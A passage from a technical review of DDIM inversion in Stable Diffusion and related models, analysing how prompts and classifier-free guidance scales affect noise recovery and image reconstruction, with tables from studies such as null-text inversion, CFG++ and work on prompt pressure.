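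The clearest support comes from EDICT, the sampler whose exact inverse removes the step error by construction. With both the empty prompt and a caption, its error was 0.015260 at 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, the same as the autoencoder's to all six decimals. The prompt had no measurable effect on reconstruction accuracy, even though the captioned runs used full-strength guidance.

In the same experiment, DDIM inversion with captions had an error of 0.42 at 50 steps and 0.51 at 1,000. These runs also used full-strength guidance, so comparing them with the empty-prompt runs doesn't show whether the captions themselves made reconstruction worse.

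Wallace and colleagues offer a little evidence on the caption's effect when guidance doesn't amplify it. For some example pictures, they compared each noise prediction with the one at the previous step, since DDIM inversion relies on the two being similar. The predictions were almost perfectly aligned from step to step for both the caption and the empty prompt, with slightly closer alignment for the empty prompt. In Mo and colleagues' reconstruction scores, by contrast, the caption did better. However, the paths in Wallace and colleagues' examples came from runs with a guidance scale of 7, so they may not show how either prompt behaves at w = 1.

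None of these papers measured the gap between prompts at several step counts. Running the caption, the empty prompt and a plainly false caption at 20, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, all at w = 1, would settle most of the question. Until then, step error looks like the best explanation of why captions help a little and why some pictures fail under any prompt. It probably isn't the only one, given the slow convergence and the rounding differences that Chen and Huang found.

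### The prompt's effect on the noise code

A prompt that hardly affects the reconstructed picture can still change the noise code, as it did in the one-dimensional example. The inversion procedure also leaves structure in the code. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski and colleagues compared DDIM codes with the noise from which a model had generated the pictures. In smooth regions such as plain sky, the codes were less varied than real noise, so the layout of the picture remained partly visible in them. They traced the problem to the first inversion steps, where Zeng and colleagues also found the worst errors. Replacing those steps with ordinary random noising gave codes that behaved more like noise and were easier to edit.

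Finding a picture's noise may not show that the model has "explained" the picture, because some of the picture may have survived in that noise, as it does when one stops the inversion early.

Watermarking offers a practical test of how much of an image's starting noise inversion can recover without the prompt. Two schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, hide a pattern in the starting noise, and the detector inverts the image to look for it. The prompt is rarely available during detection, so both schemes invert with an empty one. Images are normally generated with a real prompt and strong guidance, so the inversion follows a different path from the one that produced the image.

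The watermarking schemes work, which shows that much of the starting noise survives a mismatch between prompts. But a detector can find a watermark even if the recovered latent is inaccurate. If a scheme stores one bit in the signs of 64 numbers in the latent, and inversion recovers each sign correctly only 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote over the 64 signs would still be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The same latent could be far too inaccurate to regenerate the picture in detail.

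This outcome is milder than the one-dimensional example might suggest, where the wrong prompt moved the code from 0 to 8, probably because a caption constrains only some aspects of a picture. Most of the latent's 16,384 numbers concern details that the caption leaves open, and the noise behind those details may change little between prompts.

### Denoising error under different prompts

The prompt also shows its effect when one adds known noise to a picture and asks the network to predict it. Diffusion classifiers do this to identify what a picture contains. They write a prompt for each candidate, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and compute

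error(C) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε(zₜ, t, C)‖²

where ε is the noise that was really added and ε(zₜ, t, C) is the prediction under prompt C. The prompt with the lowest error becomes the label. It helps to use the same noise for every prompt, because the error varies a lot from one random draw to the next.

A diffusion classifier compares the model's noise prediction with the known true noise, so a wrong prediction counts as an error and a false caption can lose to a true one. Reconstruction involves no such comparison, so even a badly wrong prediction can cancel out between inversion and sampling. The same model can therefore reconstruct a cat perfectly under the prompt "dog" and still classify it correctly as a cat.

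In *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) examined the noise levels at which this difference arises. They took a picture that Stable Diffusion had generated from the prompt "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney" and measured the denoising error under that prompt and under "Two dogs playing". The two errors were very close up to about step 400 of 1,000, where there is relatively little noise, and separated only at higher noise. Prompts that described more of the picture's content gave errors closer to the original prompt's.

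The result comes from a single generated picture, but one would expect it because the cabin remains visible under light noise. In the one-dimensional example, the average squared error at σ = 0.01 is 1.02 with the wrong prompt and 1.00 with the right one. At σ = 0.5, the errors are 16.25 and 0.25.

Mahajan and colleagues used this observation to recover readable prompts from images. When they optimised a prompt over different ranges of noise, the main content had appeared once the range extended down to about step 500. Including the less noisy steps added no further meaning, so their method uses only the noisier half.

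This may help to explain why the prompt affects DDIM inversion so little at w = 1. Inversion's largest errors seem to arise near the clean picture, where the prompt affects the denoising error least. However, the two findings come from different models, and similar denoising errors don't guarantee similar predictions, because two prompts could produce errors of equal size in different directions. Mo and colleagues' 1 dB gap also shows that the prompt has some effect on inversion, however small.

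### Recovering a prompt as well as the noise

A prompt that describes a picture well still leaves most of its pixels undetermined. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore recovers a noise code as well as a readable prompt. First, a vision-language model describes the picture, CLIP supplies matching terms for style and lighting, and a language model combines the description and terms into candidate prompts. CLIP then selects the candidate that best matches the picture. Separately, the method inverts the picture with the empty prompt to obtain the noise code, then regenerates the picture from that code and the recovered prompt.

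An ablation removes one part of the method at a time to separate the contributions of prompt and noise. Its figures for the full method match those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures generated from the user prompts in DiffusionDB. The measures include similarity of CLIP embeddings, SSIM (which scores similarity of local structure) and LPIPS. Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for LPIPS.

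| Inputs to regeneration | CLIP image similarity | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered prompt and inverted noise | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |
| Recovered prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Inverted noise, no recovered prompt | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |

The recovered prompt alone reconstructed the image poorly, especially its structure. This agrees with the results of Mahajan and colleagues, whose recovered prompts produced images with an LPIPS of 0.46 on COCO. A prompt can describe a tiger on a purple wall, but it can't specify the position of every stripe.

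The row without the recovered prompt is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report a "catastrophic drop" in CLIP similarity to 0.263 and a lower SSIM, and conclude that noise alone cannot encode the full meaning of the picture. But in their published numbers, 0.263 is the LPIPS value, CLIP similarity is 0.739, and SSIM rises slightly. If those numbers are correct, removing the prompt improved the reconstruction on two of the three measures.

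That is roughly what the theory predicts, because the noise code came from the empty prompt, and adding even an excellent description departs from its path. The fall in CLIP similarity is still odd, and the example pictures show distorted subjects. The paper describes this condition as using "a null or random prompt", which makes the result harder to interpret, because a random prompt would also take the path away from the original. Its description of the experimental setup also does not give a guidance scale for regeneration.

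Liu and colleagues also present a "decoupling" theorem, which expresses the regenerated image as the sum of the original, the error of an empty-prompt reconstruction, and the change the prompt introduces. This is true by definition, since the last term is the image generated with the prompt minus the one generated without it. The theorem doesn't limit the size of that change, and it can't show that the change affects only meaning and not layout.

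The experiment extends the evidence beyond Stable Diffusion 1.x. On COCO, the full method reached an SSIM of 0.627 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.659 with SDXL and 0.653 with PixArt-α, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. The best prompt-only method for each model scored below 0.25. Inverted noise therefore carries structure that prompts miss in all three models. However, these scores don't come from comparing matching, empty and false prompts, so they don't show whether the source prompt matters as little in the newer models.

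None of these experiments used a flow-based transformer such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) cites several inversion methods for flow models, including *SteerFlow*. Flow models also generate images by following a differential equation, so the same uniqueness argument should apply to them if the steps are small enough. At practical step counts, however, the size of the error depends on how sharply the predictions change along the path, and a model that processes text and image tokens together could respond to a wrong caption quite differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

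## How strong guidance breaks inversion

At a guidance scale of w = 1, the choice between a caption and the empty prompt changes reconstruction quality by about one decibel. But most people generate at a scale of 7 or 7.5, where the caption can ruin the result. If inversion uses a lower scale than regeneration, the two runs follow different differential equations, so the picture changes no matter how small the steps are. If both runs use the same high scale, regeneration can in principle retrace the inversion path, but guidance enlarges the error from each finite step.

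### Inverting at one scale and regenerating at another

Write D for the prompt prediction minus the empty-prompt prediction at the latent zₜ. The guided prediction is then ε(zₜ, t, ∅) + w · D. Suppose that inversion at w = 1 has found exactly the right latent, so that a sampling step at w = 1 would return zₜ₋₁:

zₜ₋₁ = aₜ · zₜ + bₜ · (ε(zₜ, t, ∅) + D)

Regeneration at a higher scale starts from the same zₜ but computes

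z*ₜ₋₁ = aₜ · zₜ + bₜ · (ε(zₜ, t, ∅) + w · D)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the error that the mismatch adds in this step:

z*ₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁ = bₜ · (w − 1) · D

*SimInversion* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the general version, in which the difference between the two scales replaces w − 1. At Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5, w − 1 is 6.5.

With an empty source prompt, D is zero and the error vanishes at every guidance scale. The error would also vanish for a prompt that the network ignored. The formula doesn't depend on whether the caption is true, so a correct caption that strongly changes the predictions causes a larger error than a false one that hardly changes them.

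Taking more steps doesn't solve the problem. In the notation of the differential equation, each step adds (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) · (w − 1) · D. With more steps, each contribution is smaller but there are more of them, so the total approaches a fixed amount instead of zero.

In the one-dimensional example, the path of x = 2 under prompt A, the correct caption, stays at u = 2 at every noise level, and A's predicted noise there is 0. At σ = 2, the empty prompt's predicted noise is 0.249, so D is −0.249. A step down to σ = 1.9 at w = 7.5 moves the latent by −0.1 × 6.5 × (−0.249) = 0.16, when it should not move at all. Over the whole path from σ = 14.6, roughly the highest noise level in Stable Diffusion 1.x, guidance pushes the image away from B, the group that the caption excludes, and the image ends at about 2.8 instead of 2.

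### Using the same high scale in both directions

Matching the scales removes this error but leaves the ordinary error of DDIM inversion, which takes its prediction from the neighbouring latent. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CFG++*, split the resulting change in the guided prediction into two parts:

change in guided prediction = change in empty-prompt prediction + w × change in D

If the empty-prompt prediction barely differs between neighbouring latents, the second part dominates, and the error grows in proportion to w. The error then depends on how fast D changes along the path, since even a large D would cancel exactly between the two directions if it stayed constant.

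In the example, at σ = 2 and u = 2, the prediction under A alone changes by 0.47 for each unit the latent moves. At w = 7.5, the prediction changes by 1.79, so the same small displacement of the latent causes almost four times the error. Smaller steps help in this case because the uniqueness proof applies once the scales agree.

*Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-Driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of error with plain DDIM inversion and Stable Diffusion. Its guidance scale follows the convention used here, and the entries are PSNR in decibels.

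| Regeneration scale | Inverted at 0 | At 1 | At 2.5 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.36 | 17.16 | 14.51 | 11.30 |
| 1 | 19.79 | 21.94 | 15.73 | 11.48 |
| 2.5 | 17.04 | 18.22 | 18.13 | 11.70 |
| 5 | 14.88 | 15.47 | 15.74 | 12.12 |
| 7.5 | 13.64 | 14.02 | 14.24 | 12.06 |

In a related test on 128 COCO photographs, the autoencoder alone reached 26.22 dB and DDIM inversion from scale 0 to 7.5 reached 13.64 dB. The 13.64 dB figure also appears in the table, so the photographs are probably the same.

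For each inversion scale, the score is best when regeneration uses the same scale, and Dong and colleagues conclude from this that a mismatch amplifies the accumulated error. They also point out that the matched scores fall from 21.94 dB at a scale of 1 to 12.12 dB at 5. Without extra guidance, the caption scores 0.6 dB higher than the empty prompt, a slightly smaller advantage than Mo and colleagues found.

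For a given regeneration scale, however, the relevant comparison is within a row, where inverting at the same scale often gives a worse reconstruction than inverting at a different one. For regeneration at 5, inverting at 5 gives 12.12 dB, while inverting at 1 gives 15.47 dB and even inverting with no caption gives 14.88 dB. The last column hardly varies, which suggests that inversion at 5 has already gone badly wrong before regeneration starts. With plain DDIM inversion at high guidance, the amplified step error can therefore do more harm than the mismatch between scales, so the usual practice of inverting at 1 makes sense despite the mismatch.

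The mismatch formula also doesn't predict all the scores in the table. Going from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 changes the scale by the same amount, but the scores are 19.79 and 17.16 dB. The formula gives the error of one step from a correct latent. After that step, the network receives a latent that the inversion didn't produce, and its later predictions depend on where that latent lies.

### The case for a source scale near 0.5

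Many editing methods regenerate the picture twice from one noise code. A source run uses the source prompt to reproduce the photograph, and a target run uses the target prompt to make the change. The method copies information from the source run to the target run. Usually, inversion uses a guidance scale of w = 1 and both runs use w = 7.5. Qian and colleagues keep w = 7.5 for the target run but give the source run the same low scale as the inversion.

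They prove that matched scales recover the source image perfectly, but the proof assumes that each inversion step already uses the exact prediction. To choose the scale, they therefore look at the step error. Let x be the change in the prompt prediction between neighbouring latents and y the change in the empty-prompt prediction. The guided prediction changes by w · x + (1 − w) · y, and the length of this vector is smallest at

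w = (y − x) · y / ‖x − y‖²

If x and y are perpendicular, this becomes ‖y‖² / (‖x‖² + ‖y‖²), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when both changes are equally large.

The weak point is the assumption that x and y are perpendicular. Both come from the same network applied to the same two latents, so they are likely to be similar. If x were exactly 0.9 times y, the error would be zero at w = 10, far outside the proposed range. Qian and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that is smallest at w = 0 or w = 1, so the theory alone doesn't single out 0.5.

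The experiments support a low matched scale much more clearly than that particular value. They used the 700 PIE-Bench images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50 steps. All the scores are for the edited images. PSNR covers only the background that the edit should leave unchanged, structure distance measures changes in layout, and the CLIP score measures similarity to the target prompt.

| Scale for inversion and source run | Background PSNR (dB) | Structure distance (× 10⁻³) | CLIP score (× 100) |
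|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 7.5 (usual practice) | 17.87 | 69.43 | 25.01 |
| 0 | 24.93 | 20.00 | 24.90 |
| 0.2 | 25.47 | 17.55 | 25.06 |
| 0.5 | 25.89 | 15.75 | 25.18 |
| 0.8 | 25.88 | 15.66 | 25.17 |
| 1 | 25.75 | 16.05 | 25.20 |
| 2 | 24.88 | 20.52 | 24.80 |

Matching the guidance scales at 1 raised background PSNR by almost 8 dB. Lowering the matched scale from 1 to 0.5 added another 0.14 dB, and 0.8 did as well as 0.5 on most measures. With MasaCtrl, a different editing method, a scale of 0.2 gave the best background score. Scales of 0, 0.5 and 1 ranked in the same order on background PSNR with 30, 50 and 100 steps.

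Results for individual pictures vary more than these averages. For a portrait of a man, the reconstruction error at w = 1 was more than twice the error at w = 0, and 0.2 was best. For a picture of a cat, 0.8 was best, and 1 gave a lower error than 0. A middle value is therefore a reasonable default when the kind of picture is unknown. Setting the source scale to 0, which removes the caption from the source predictions, lowered reconstruction quality by less than 1 dB compared with a scale of 1.

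### Guidance beyond realistic pictures

Chung and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why high guidance causes trouble. Realistic pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible latents, and this part is known as the data manifold. At every step, the guided estimate of the clean picture is

guided estimate = (1 − w) × empty-prompt estimate + w × prompt estimate

When w is between 0 and 1, the guided estimate lies between the empty-prompt estimate and the prompt estimate, and it stays on the manifold if the manifold is roughly flat in that region. When w is above 1, the guided estimate lies beyond the prompt estimate and may leave the manifold. In the one-dimensional example at σ = 2, the estimates for u = 2 are 1.5 under the empty prompt and 2 under A. At w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 5.2, more than six standard deviations above the centre of what A describes. Chung and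 colleagues observed something similar in real samples, where the estimated pictures shifted abruptly and became oversaturated early in generation.

Their sampler, CFG++, makes the clean estimate with a scale λ between 0 and 1 and then adds back the noise predicted under the empty prompt:

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀(λ) + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε(zₜ, t, ∅)

Even a small λ has a strong effect on the image. The CFG++ paper found that, with 50 steps, λ = 0.6 gave images closest to those from ordinary guidance at 7.5, and λ = 1 corresponded to 12.5. When 5,000 COCO images were inverted and reconstructed, CFG++ gave better reconstructions than ordinary guidance at every pair of corresponding scales. In the examples shown in the paper, DDIM inversion under ordinary guidance failed to reproduce the original images.

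The CFG++ paper attributes the better inversion to the error growing with λ instead of the much larger w. This comparison is incomplete because the two samplers multiply the predictions by different coefficients. Ordinary guidance multiplies an error in the prediction by the small step coefficient before it reaches the latent, while CFG++ multiplies it by the full noise factor √(1 − αₜ).

Chung and colleagues also note that ordinary guidance would reproduce CFG++ if its scale varied appropriately from step to step. In the notation of the differential equation, that scale is λ · σₜ / (σₜ − σₜ₋₁). With λ = 0.6 and 50 steps, Stable Diffusion's noise levels give a scale of about 5.5 at the start of sampling, about 9 halfway through and roughly 1 to 3 in the last few steps. DDIM inversion makes its worst errors near the clean picture, so the improvement may come more from weaker guidance there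 than from the small value of λ.

Leaving the manifold also can't fully explain why inversion fails, because the uniqueness proof doesn't require realistic latents. Extreme latents probably harm inversion indirectly, because small changes to them may sharply change the network's output.

### Solving each inversion step by repetition

Fixed-point inversion reduces the step error without changing the sampler. Instead of using the prediction at zₜ₋₁ once, it computes a first guess for zₜ, asks the network for the prediction at that guess, and uses the answer to improve the guess:

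new zₜ = (zₜ₋₁ − bₜ · ε(current zₜ, t, C)) / aₜ

If the guesses converge, they converge to the latent from which one sampling step leads exactly to zₜ₋₁. In the earlier one-number step, aₜ = 1.2 and bₜ = −0.44. If the network predicts half its input and the true latent is 1, then zₜ₋₁ is 0.98. Starting from 0.98, the next three guesses are 0.9963, 0.9993 and 0.9999, approaching the true latent of 1.

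Each repetition multiplies the remaining error by 0.44 / 1.2 = 0.37 times the slope of the prediction, which is 0.5 here. The method converges while the slope stays below about 2.7, but guidance can raise it above that limit. If the slope is 0.5 under the empty prompt and 0.9 under the caption, the guided slope is 0.9 at w = 1 but 0.5 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.3 at w = 7, where each repetition makes the error about 20% larger. Above the limit, the sampling step may also map two different latents to the same result, and then no solver could recover which one produced the image.

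In *Effective Real Image Editing with Accelerated Iterative Diffusion Inversion*, Pan, Gherardi and colleagues tested AIDI, an accelerated version, on 5,000 COCO images with their captions. Without extra guidance, AIDI was nearly exact, and with 20 steps it reduced LPIPS from 0.148 to 0.063. Accuracy fell as the guidance scale rose, and they concede that AIDI does not yet invert reliably at large scales. Their editing method therefore inverts at a guidance scale of 1 and applies stronger guidance only in the regions that should change. EDICT stayed exact in their tests with as few as 10 steps.

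### Reconstructing pictures whose noise is known

With a photograph, it is hard to tell whether inversion failed because of the guidance or because the model could never have produced that picture under that caption. Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues (2026), in *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?*, removed the second possibility by using only pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated itself. (This is a different study from the one by Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani on recovering noise in models without text.)

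The experiment generated 7,000 pictures by combining each of PIE-Bench's 700 source prompts with the same ten starting latents. Each picture was then inverted by fixed-point inversion and regenerated. All three stages used the same prompt, 50 DDIM steps and a guidance scale of w = 7, so there was no mismatch between them. Inversion started from the final latent of the generation run, before any decoding, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error did not limit the scores.

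The mean PSNR was 40.61 dB, but scores ranged from 6.08 to 69.61 dB, with a standard deviation of 20.35 dB. Some reconstructions were almost exact, while others had little in common with the original.

The ten starting latents had nearly equal averages, between 38.90 and 44.25 dB, so none was good or bad in general. The prompt averages ranged from 11.24 to 64.09 dB. In an analysis of variance, the prompt explained 38.9% of the variation and the latent 0.56%. Most of the remaining 60% comes from particular combinations of prompt and latent rather than random noise, because the procedure is deterministic apart from rounding.

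Zeng and colleagues describe three kinds of prompt. Easy prompts, such as "a puppy is sitting in a field of dandelions", give good reconstructions from most latents, while hard prompts fail from most latents. Intermediate prompts succeed from some latents and fail from others, often with no partly accurate reconstructions.

### Prompt pressure

To find out why prompts differ, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly each one steers generation. Their "prompt pressure" for one step is

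pressure = w × |bₜ| × ‖D‖

and they add it up over all 50 steps. This is also the size of the error that one step would add if someone inverted with the empty prompt and regenerated at w. In their experiment the scales match, so pressure can only affect the reconstruction indirectly.

Average pressure and average PSNR had a correlation of −0.693 across the 700 prompts. Across individual pictures the correlation was −0.458, so pressure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in PSNR. Ten prompts of each kind were then selected for a closer comparison.

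| Prompts | Mean PSNR (dB) | Standard deviation (dB) | Mean total pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.62 | 2.89 | 24.28 |
| Intermediate | 40.06 | 23.48 | 42.36 |
| Hard | 11.79 | 3.04 | 65.00 |

Pressure separates the groups but barely predicts which pictures succeed within the intermediate group, where the correlation was only −0.089. The prompt "a plant against a wall" had a pressure of 22.26 with one latent and 22.14 with another, but the first reconstruction reached 8.62 dB and the second 64.50 dB. Zeng and colleagues also examined how pressure was distributed over the steps, including its peaks and concentration, and found no pattern that distinguished successes from failures.

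The formula for matched guidance suggests a reason. Pressure measures the size of D, but the step error depends on how fast D changes when the latent moves slightly. When a prompt has a large D, that D probably also tends to change rapidly, which would explain the overall correlation. On a single path, however, one short stretch of rapid change could make the repetition diverge while barely affecting a total over 50 steps.

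### Squirrels, dogs and paraphrases

Similar prompts can produce images that differ greatly in how hard they are to reconstruct. "A squirrel is sitting on top of a wooden fence" averaged 14.23 dB, while "a yellow apple sitting on top of a wooden table" averaged 44.63 dB. To separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings, Zeng and colleagues combined 14 subjects with 10 contexts and generated ten pictures for each combination.

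The subject affected reconstruction more than the context did. Squirrels averaged 14.99 dB and were hard to reconstruct in every context, while dogs averaged 47.70, birds 46.68, puppies 46.01 and cats 44.76. Context averages ranged only from 25.76 dB for a transparent glass jar to 37.71 dB for grass. Subject explained 25.3% of the variance and context 3.0%, so most of it again came from particular combinations and latents. Each subject's average covers about a hundred pictures, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between squirrels and dogs.

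They also had ChatGPT write ten paraphrases for each of three ideas and tested each paraphrase with ten latents. Results for a squirrel on a wooden fence stayed between 12.78 and 17.08 dB across its paraphrases, and those for Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* stayed between 7.70 and 12.84 dB. For a cat on a wooden table, the averages ranged from 30.34 dB ("a cat positioned on top of a brown wooden table") to 54.32 dB ("a cat seated on the surface of a wooden table").

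Zeng and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that wording can move a borderline idea between difficulty levels. If these reconstructions vary as much as those of the intermediate prompts, an average over ten latents has a standard error of about 7 dB, and ten such averages would typically span more than 20 dB by chance. The wording with the lowest score also adds the word "brown", which slightly changes the meaning. The results for the squirrel and the print are stronger, because every paraphrase failed.

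### Matched against mismatched scales

In a final test, Zeng and colleagues compared inversion at a guidance scale of 1 with inversion at 7, using AIDI as the solver and regenerating at 7 in both cases. They added SkipInv, a variant of fixed-point inversion that starts at a scale of 7. When a step fails to converge, SkipInv first takes smaller corrections. If that isn't enough, it lowers the scale for that step and all later inversion steps. Regeneration then uses the same scale as inversion at each step.

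The first two rows of the table give the negative logarithm of the squared error in the starting noise and in the regenerated latent, so higher is better. The last row compares the edited picture with the original. The edits were made with Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses attention maps from the source run.

| Score | AIDI, inverted at 1 | AIDI, inverted at 7 | SkipInv | True starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
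| Accuracy of starting noise | 4.03 | 9.05 | 9.35 | – |
| Accuracy of regenerated latent | 1.82 | 9.83 | 12.21 | – |
| CLIP score of edit | 0.3081 | 0.3079 | 0.3102 | 0.3121 |
| PSNR of edit (dB) | 17.56 | 20.92 | 22.30 | 22.76 |

When inversion used a guidance scale of 1, the error grew from the starting noise to the regenerated latent. When inversion and regeneration used the same scale, it shrank slightly. The edits followed the target prompt about equally well in both cases but preserved different amounts of the original image, so a user who checked only whether the requested change appeared would hardly have noticed the mismatch.

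This seems to contradict the table from Dong and colleagues, where inverting at guidance 5 was the worst choice for regenerating at guidance 5. The solvers probably account for much of the difference. Dong and colleagues used plain DDIM inversion, which makes the full step error at high guidance, and AIDI removes most of that error when it converges. The pictures also matter, because a picture generated at w = 7 has a sampling path at w = 7 that leads to it from an ordinary noise code, and a photograph is not guaranteed to have one.

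### Failed reconstruction and missing concepts

Stable Diffusion generated every picture in the study by Zeng and colleagues from the same prompt that later failed to reconstruct it. The low PSNR of the squirrel reconstructions can't show that the model lacks the concept of a squirrel, because PSNR compared them with the model's own output. Even if some of the original pictures contained poor squirrels, an ideal inversion would have reproduced them.

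If anything, high pressure suggests that the model has learned the concept in the prompt. The hardest prompts tend to be those that change the network's predictions most, and a prompt that didn't affect the predictions would behave like the empty prompt and create no pressure. Using reconstruction under strong guidance to test what the model has learned would rank dogs far above squirrels and put *The Great Wave* near the bottom, although a model trained on web images has probably learned such a famous print. High pressure doesn't prove that the model has learned a concept, however, since an arbitrary shift in the predictions would also produce it.

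The study covers one model from 2022, one guidance scale and only generated pictures. Its main experiment used a simple solver that stopped as soon as the error in a step increased. SkipInv's better results suggest that this solver caused some of the failures, so a prompt that is hard for fixed-point inversion may be easier for another method. EDICT reconstructed captioned photographs exactly under full-strength guidance, so high guidance need not prevent recovery.

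There is much less evidence for newer models. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the latent moves between noise and picture. Mismatched scales should cause the same kind of error in these models, with the difference between two velocities in place of D. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) explains that FLUX-dev receives the guidance scale as an input and approximates the guided result in a single call. It therefore doesn't compute two predictions at each step, but changing the scale between inversion and regeneration would still change the latent's path.

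Inversion has not become easier with these models. *Delta Rectified Flow Sampling for Text-to-Image Editing* (2025) reports a much larger reconstruction error for Stable Diffusion 3 than for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every step, and suggests that the different noise schedule and the use of velocities may be responsible. Duan, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *SlerpFlow*, still describe fast and accurate inversion of FLUX as a bottleneck, which they attribute to the step error of simple solvers. *Rectified-CFG++ for Flow Based Models* (2025) adapts the idea behind CFG++ to these models. None of this work establishes whether prompts for FLUX fall into easy, intermediate and hard groups, or whether squirrels are harder than dogs.

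## Corrected inversion methods and the random-caption test

Plain DDIM inversion rarely reconstructs an image accurately under strong guidance. Several methods therefore correct the sampling path as it runs by comparing it with a path saved during inversion. The best known, null-text inversion, reconstructs photographs accurately even with randomly chosen captions. However, it corrects toward a saved path that leads back to the photograph regardless of the caption.

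### Null-text inversion

Mokady and colleagues keep the network and the caption's embedding fixed and adjust only the embedding of the empty prompt, also called the "null text", which guidance uses at every step.

1. Run DDIM inversion on the photograph at w = 1 with the source prompt, and save every latent along the way, from z*₀ (the encoded photograph) to z*_T (the noise code).
2. Set the guidance scale to 7.5 and start sampling from z*_T.
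3. At each step, compute where the guided step would lead and measure its squared distance from the saved latent z*ₜ₋₁. Reduce this distance by gradient descent on the empty-prompt embedding, usually with ten updates.
4. Take the step with the tuned embedding. Start the next step from the latent this reaches, and use the tuned embedding as the first guess for the next one.

The result is a noise code and 50 tuned embeddings, one for each step. Each step starts from the latent that sampling has reached, not the saved one, so that the corrections fit the path that regeneration follows. Inverting one picture takes 40 to 120 seconds on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, and the user can then make any number of edits from the same inversion.

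The guidance formula shows what the tuning has to achieve. Suppose that sampling has followed the saved path as far as step t, and let ε* be the noise prediction that inversion used to get from z*ₜ₋₁ to z*ₜ. The next sampling step lands on the saved path only if the guided prediction equals ε*. Solving for the empty-prompt prediction gives

tuned empty-prompt prediction = caption prediction + (caption prediction − ε*) / (w − 1)

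The difference in brackets is the ordinary step error of DDIM inversion, which is already small, and dividing it by 6.5 makes it smaller. The tuned empty prompt must therefore produce almost the same prediction as the caption.

For example, suppose the caption's prediction is 0.50, the saved prediction is 0.52 and the untuned empty prompt's prediction is 0.40. Guidance at 7.5 then gives 7.5 × 0.50 − 6.5 × 0.40 = 1.15, more than twice the saved value. To bring the guided prediction to 0.52, tuning has to raise the empty-prompt prediction from 0.40 to about 0.497. That is so close to the caption's 0.50 that guidance has little difference to amplify. The scale is still set to 7.5, but the source run behaves like a run at w = 1 with its step error removed.

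### The random-caption test

Mokady and colleagues tested the method on 100 image-caption pairs selected at random from the COCO validation set. They used Stable Diffusion's default settings of 50 steps and w = 7.5, varied the number of updates per step from 1 to 20, and plotted the average PSNR. When the images were paired with their own captions, the reconstructions were good after 250 updates in total and close to the limit set by the autoencoder after 500.

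They then gave each picture a caption drawn at random from the collection. The algorithm takes a single source prompt, so it used the wrong caption for both the saved path and the tuning. The optimisation still converged to the autoencoder ceiling, and they concluded that their inversion is robust to the choice of caption. The published result is an average curve with a few example pictures, so it doesn't show whether the worst-fitting captions were harder to correct.

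This outcome is expected because the formula for the tuned prediction doesn't depend on whether the caption is true. With a caption about surfing, tuning makes the empty prompt's prediction match the surfing caption's, guidance cancels, and sampling retraces the saved path, whose last target is the encoded photograph.

The test therefore doesn't show that strong guidance under a false caption is harmless, because the mismatch between the scales would still damage the picture without the tuning. It also doesn't show that the network ignores the caption, since the tuning would have more to cancel if the caption had a larger effect on the predictions. The number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy would probably be a better measure of the caption's effect than the final PSNR.

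### How much freedom the tuning has

Each of the 77 vectors in the empty prompt's embedding has 768 numbers, according to Miyake and colleagues. One embedding therefore has 59,136 numbers. The 50 embeddings together have 2,956,800, about 180 times the 16,384 in the latent and nearly four times the 786,432 in the uncompressed picture. Even at a single step, the tuning can adjust about 3.6 numbers for every number in the latent it has to match.

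This count overstates the tuning's freedom. The embeddings affect the picture only through the cross-attention layers, many different changes to them probably have the same effect, and the tuning makes few updates. The other versions of the method that Mokady and colleagues tried show better what the tuning can and can't do.

| Version | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Separate embedding for each step, own caption | Near the autoencoder ceiling after 500 updates |
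| Separate embedding for each step, random caption | Converges to the ceiling |
| One embedding shared by all steps | Accurate only after 7,500 updates, about 30 minutes |
| Saved path made by adding random noise to the photograph | Much larger initial error, slower convergence |
| No saved path, fresh random noise at every update | Worse than uncorrected DDIM inversion |
| Caption's embedding tuned instead of the empty prompt's | Comparable to the full method |

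The shared embedding still has more numbers than the latent, and it can reconstruct the photograph given enough time. But without a saved path, the tuning had to make every random starting noise lead to the same photograph, and it failed. The tuned embeddings evidently can't force an arbitrary path towards the photograph, at least not in a practical number of updates. They work because DDIM inversion supplies a path that already comes close to it.

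Mokady and colleagues chose w = 1 for the saved path after trying guidance scales from 1 to 8. As the scale rose, the initial reconstruction got worse and the noise code's log-likelihood under a standard normal distribution fell. They used this likelihood to estimate editability because the model is designed to start from normally distributed noise.

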